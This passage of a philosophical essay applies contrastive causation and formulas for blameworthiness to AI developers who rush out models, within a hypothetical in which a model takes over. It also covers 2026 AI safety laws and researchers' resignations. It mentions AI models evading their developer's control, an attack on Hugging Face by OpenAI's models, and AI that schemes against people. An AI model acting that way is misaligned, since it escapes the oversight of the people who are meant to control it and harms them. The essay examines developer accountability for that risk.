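A contrast can also make someone seem less to blame. Björnsson and Persson apply an argument by the philosopher Al Mele to John, who is ruined by a businessman, later comes across him alone in the woods, and shoots him. A second John is exactly like the first until the moment of decision, but doesn't shoot. Nothing in John's character explains the difference, so it looks like luck, and the first John seems less responsible. Björnsson and Persson think this happens because both Johns have the same murderous motives, so comparing them draws attention away from those motives.

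The engineer's question can do the same for a reckless company. If we compare the takeover with the equally hasty release of an aligned model, the haste is part of the background. If both companies also took the same care in training, the one that caused the takeover was merely unlucky, but both companies gambled. Similarly, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks it is partly a matter of luck that Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

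Björnsson and Persson recommend relying on judgments made from everyday perspectives rather than on those that sceptical arguments produce. This helps with the two Johns, but the regulator and the engineer both have everyday perspectives. To choose between their perspectives, we would have to ask when it is right to hold someone responsible. Björnsson and Persson mention one possible answer, which is that it is right when the practice has good consequences.

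### What courts compare

A court can't leave the contrast to whoever is asking. Schaffer (2011), in *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, argues that the law already specifies it. He thinks courts applying the but-for test are really asking whether the victim would have fared better if the defendant had acted lawfully. On this reading, the cause contrast is lawful conduct and the outcome contrast is a better result for the victim.

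Weber and De Bal describe his example of a lifeguard who naps on duty while a boy drowns. Napping rather than paying attention caused the drowning, but napping rather than wandering off for a cigarette did not, because the boy would have drowned either way. A lawyer who used the second comparison to defend the lifeguard would fail, since the lifeguard had no more right to wander off than to nap.

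Blame also depends on the outcome contrast. When an unlicensed surgeon operates and the patient dies, the case against him is much stronger if proper treatment would have given the patient another forty years than if the patient would have died that day anyway. Similarly, the case against a rushed release is weaker if caution would only have delayed the takeover by six months.

There is often more than one way to act lawfully, however, and Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, complains that Schaffer does not explain which one to use for the comparison. In *The Empire Jamaica*, the owners of a ship breached their duty by sending it to sea with an unlicensed officer, who fell asleep, and the ship crashed. The court held that the breach did not cause the damage, because the officer was generally competent and a licence would not have kept him awake. But the owners could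 also have obeyed the law by keeping the ship in port, which would have prevented the crash. Schaffer would need to explain why the voyage should not be compared with that alternative.

Broadbent answers that the breach must be compared with simply meeting the duty, not with meeting it in one particular way. The law did not require the owners to stay in port. They could have hired a licensed officer, who might have fallen asleep just as easily. Broadbent also excludes comparisons that depart needlessly from the facts, such as one in which a driver avoids a crash by having a stroke a few seconds earlier. On his account, which comparison is appropriate is a question of law, and whether the breach then made a difference is a question of fact.

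### Legal duties on AI developers in 2026

The right comparison for an AI developer in court therefore depends on what it had a duty to do. Courts might no longer exist after a takeover, but the same rules would apply after a near miss or a smaller disaster.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents.

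New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations will have to publish reports on them and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will also have to register and publish a safety framework. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control and so contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state announced an enforcement team in November.

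The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Its safety chapter lists loss of control among the risks, and companies that sign it commit to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

| Rules | In force in 2026? | Do they require caution? | Do they require alignment? |
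|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Only as much as the developer's own framework promises | No |
| RAISE Act | No | Not through its duties to register, publish and report | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that signed it | Yes, if the risks are otherwise unacceptable | No, but alignment is one way to make the risks acceptable |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California and New York laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Breaches of such duties often fail Broadbent's test. If the company in the story never published a framework, it could have published one and still released the model on the same day. This breach therefore did not cause the takeover, just as the officer's missing licence did not cause the shipwreck.

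Now suppose the company's published framework promised six months of testing, and the company broke that promise. Keeping it would have meant a cautious deployment, so the breach seems to pass the test. The company's lawyers might answer that SB 53 allows developers to revise their frameworks, so the company could have obeyed the law by weakening its promise first. A court might well call that a gratuitous departure from the facts. If courts accepted the argument, even the careful companies that promised the most could escape liability by pointing out that they could have promised less.

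The company could, however, have met a commitment to keep risks acceptable either by holding the model back or by aligning it. In the story, either step would have prevented the takeover. A claimant would not have to choose between the regulator's contrast and the engineer's, because breaching the commitment made a difference relative to both.

The two state laws rely on fines, so someone seeking compensation would probably have to sue for ordinary negligence. The court would then ask what a reasonable developer would have done, so the comparison with a developer that held back under equal pressure would matter again.

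### A formula for blameworthiness

Legal causation is usually a matter of yes or no, but blame comes in degrees. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a way to measure it. They compare the action someone took, *a*, with an alternative, *a′*. First, they work out how much more likely *a* made the bad outcome:

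δ = max(0, Pr(outcome if *a*) − Pr(outcome if *a′*))

Then they reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost the person more:

Blameworthiness of *a* relative to *a′* = δ × [N − max(c(*a′*) − c(*a*), 0)] / N

Here c is the cost of an action, which can include effort, time, emotional strain or danger. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes cost matter less. The formula includes cost because of cases like Bob's, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life and did nothing. Whether Tom died depended entirely on whether Bob acted, but we don't usually blame people for declining to sacrifice themselves.

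Suppose a developer can rush its model out, hold it back, or align it first. The risks come from the earlier calculation and, like the costs, are invented. N is 10, and rushing has a cost of 0 and a 60% risk of takeover.

| Alternative to rushing | Risk of takeover | Cost | δ | Reduced for cost | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10% | 4 | 0.50 | × 6/10 | 0.30 |
| Align first | 2% | 8 | 0.58 | × 2/10 | 0.116 |

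Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take the highest figure as the overall degree of blameworthiness, so the developer's is 0.30. Aligning the model first would have been safer than holding it back but would have cost twice as much, so the developer is less to blame for not doing it.

This ranking depends on N. If N is 100, the figures become 0.48 for holding back and about 0.53 for aligning first, and the order changes at N = 33. Even if they agree about every risk and cost, people who give the developer's costs a lot of weight will mainly blame it for not holding back, while people who give those costs little weight will mainly blame it for not aligning the model first.

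Competitive pressure raises the cost of holding back in the formula. If the developer had no rivals, that cost might be 1 instead of 4, and the developer's blameworthiness relative to holding back would be 0.50 × 9/10 = 0.45. The race lowers this to 0.30, so it partly excuses the developer. Whether lost market share should count as a cost is a moral question, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of costs partly to whoever applies the formula.

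We also have to decide whose probabilities to use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning that it is dangerous for patients with a certain heart condition. He sincerely thinks it is safe, but we should judge him by the probability of harm he would have assigned had he read the warning. Similarly, a developer that skips its tests can't defend itself by saying it didn't know what they would have shown, though it has a better defence if they would have found nothing.

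### If a rival would have done the same

When everyone races, the formula awkwardly implies that each developer is nearly blameless. Suppose that a rival would have released an equally dangerous model a week later, so holding back would have lowered the risk only from 60% to 55%. The developer's blameworthiness relative to holding back is then 0.05 × 6/10 = 0.03. The same calculation applies to its rivals.

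*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) examines this problem with a hundred fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman correctly expects that at least ten others will overfish, so he does too. None could have saved the fish alone, but as a group they are clearly to blame.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore compare what happened with what the group could have achieved by coordinating, and reduce the blame according to how hard coordinating would have been. The group is hardly to blame if the fishermen had no common language, but very much to blame if they could easily have agreed on a limit, whether or not anyone wanted to. Friedenberg and Halpern then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members.

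Suppose that three similar companies could lower the risk from 60% to 10%, but only if all three held back, at a total extra cost of 4 on the same scale of 10. The group's blameworthiness is 0.30. Judged alone, each company would score zero, because neither one company nor two could have lowered the risk without the rest. For the same reason, the Shapley value divides the group's score equally, giving each company 0.10.

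Blame then depends largely on how hard it would have been to coordinate. Companies that could have agreed on a slowdown but never tried are like fishermen who speak the same language. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The letter makes it harder for the companies to say that nobody had thought of coordinating, though it does not show that coordinating would have been easy.

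### The accusations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. In a statement reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". No takeover has happened, so he was blaming them for the risk they were taking. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula suits this kind of accusation because it uses the probabilities from before the outcome is known.

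Coxon's alternative was mainly a coordinated slowdown. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies on pace more viable, and that preventing a global race might require a sacrifice as great as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also thought nobody should try to hurry alignment unless they were extraordinarily confident that there was no better course.

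This choice of alternative affects how strong the companies' defence is. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves despite the risk. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes their position as a trap in which nobody believes they can stop alone. The defence has some force if the alternative is for one company to stop alone, as it does for each fisherman, but it is much weaker if the alternative is for the companies to stop together.

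Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger. He wrote that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. If he is right, it would be unfair to blame Anthropic for failing to choose an aligned superintelligence, since it doesn't know how to build one. But then it is more urgent to ask why anyone is trying to build superintelligence now. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

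Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was less willing to accept the race as an excuse. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September, he complained that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solutions, and plead that they are locked in a race. In an open letter published on 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) accepts that shareholders, profits and rivals constrain chief executives. But he rejects the argument that each company or country must build such AI first, because he thinks none of them is prepared to do so safely.

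Bengio offers two alternatives, which are to slow down or to build a different kind of AI, designed from the start not to scheme against people. His non-profit LawZero is trying to build such an AI. This alternative is close to the engineer's contrast, but it is not yet available. Bengio says that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people, so building it partly depends on slowing down.

Coxon also asks researchers at the leading companies to consider leaving, though he says he does not judge those who stay. A researcher could object that someone else would take the job, just as a company objects that a rival would release the model. Coxon anticipates this reply and urges researchers to call for different conditions instead of keeping their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Many of them could do this together without anyone having to resign.
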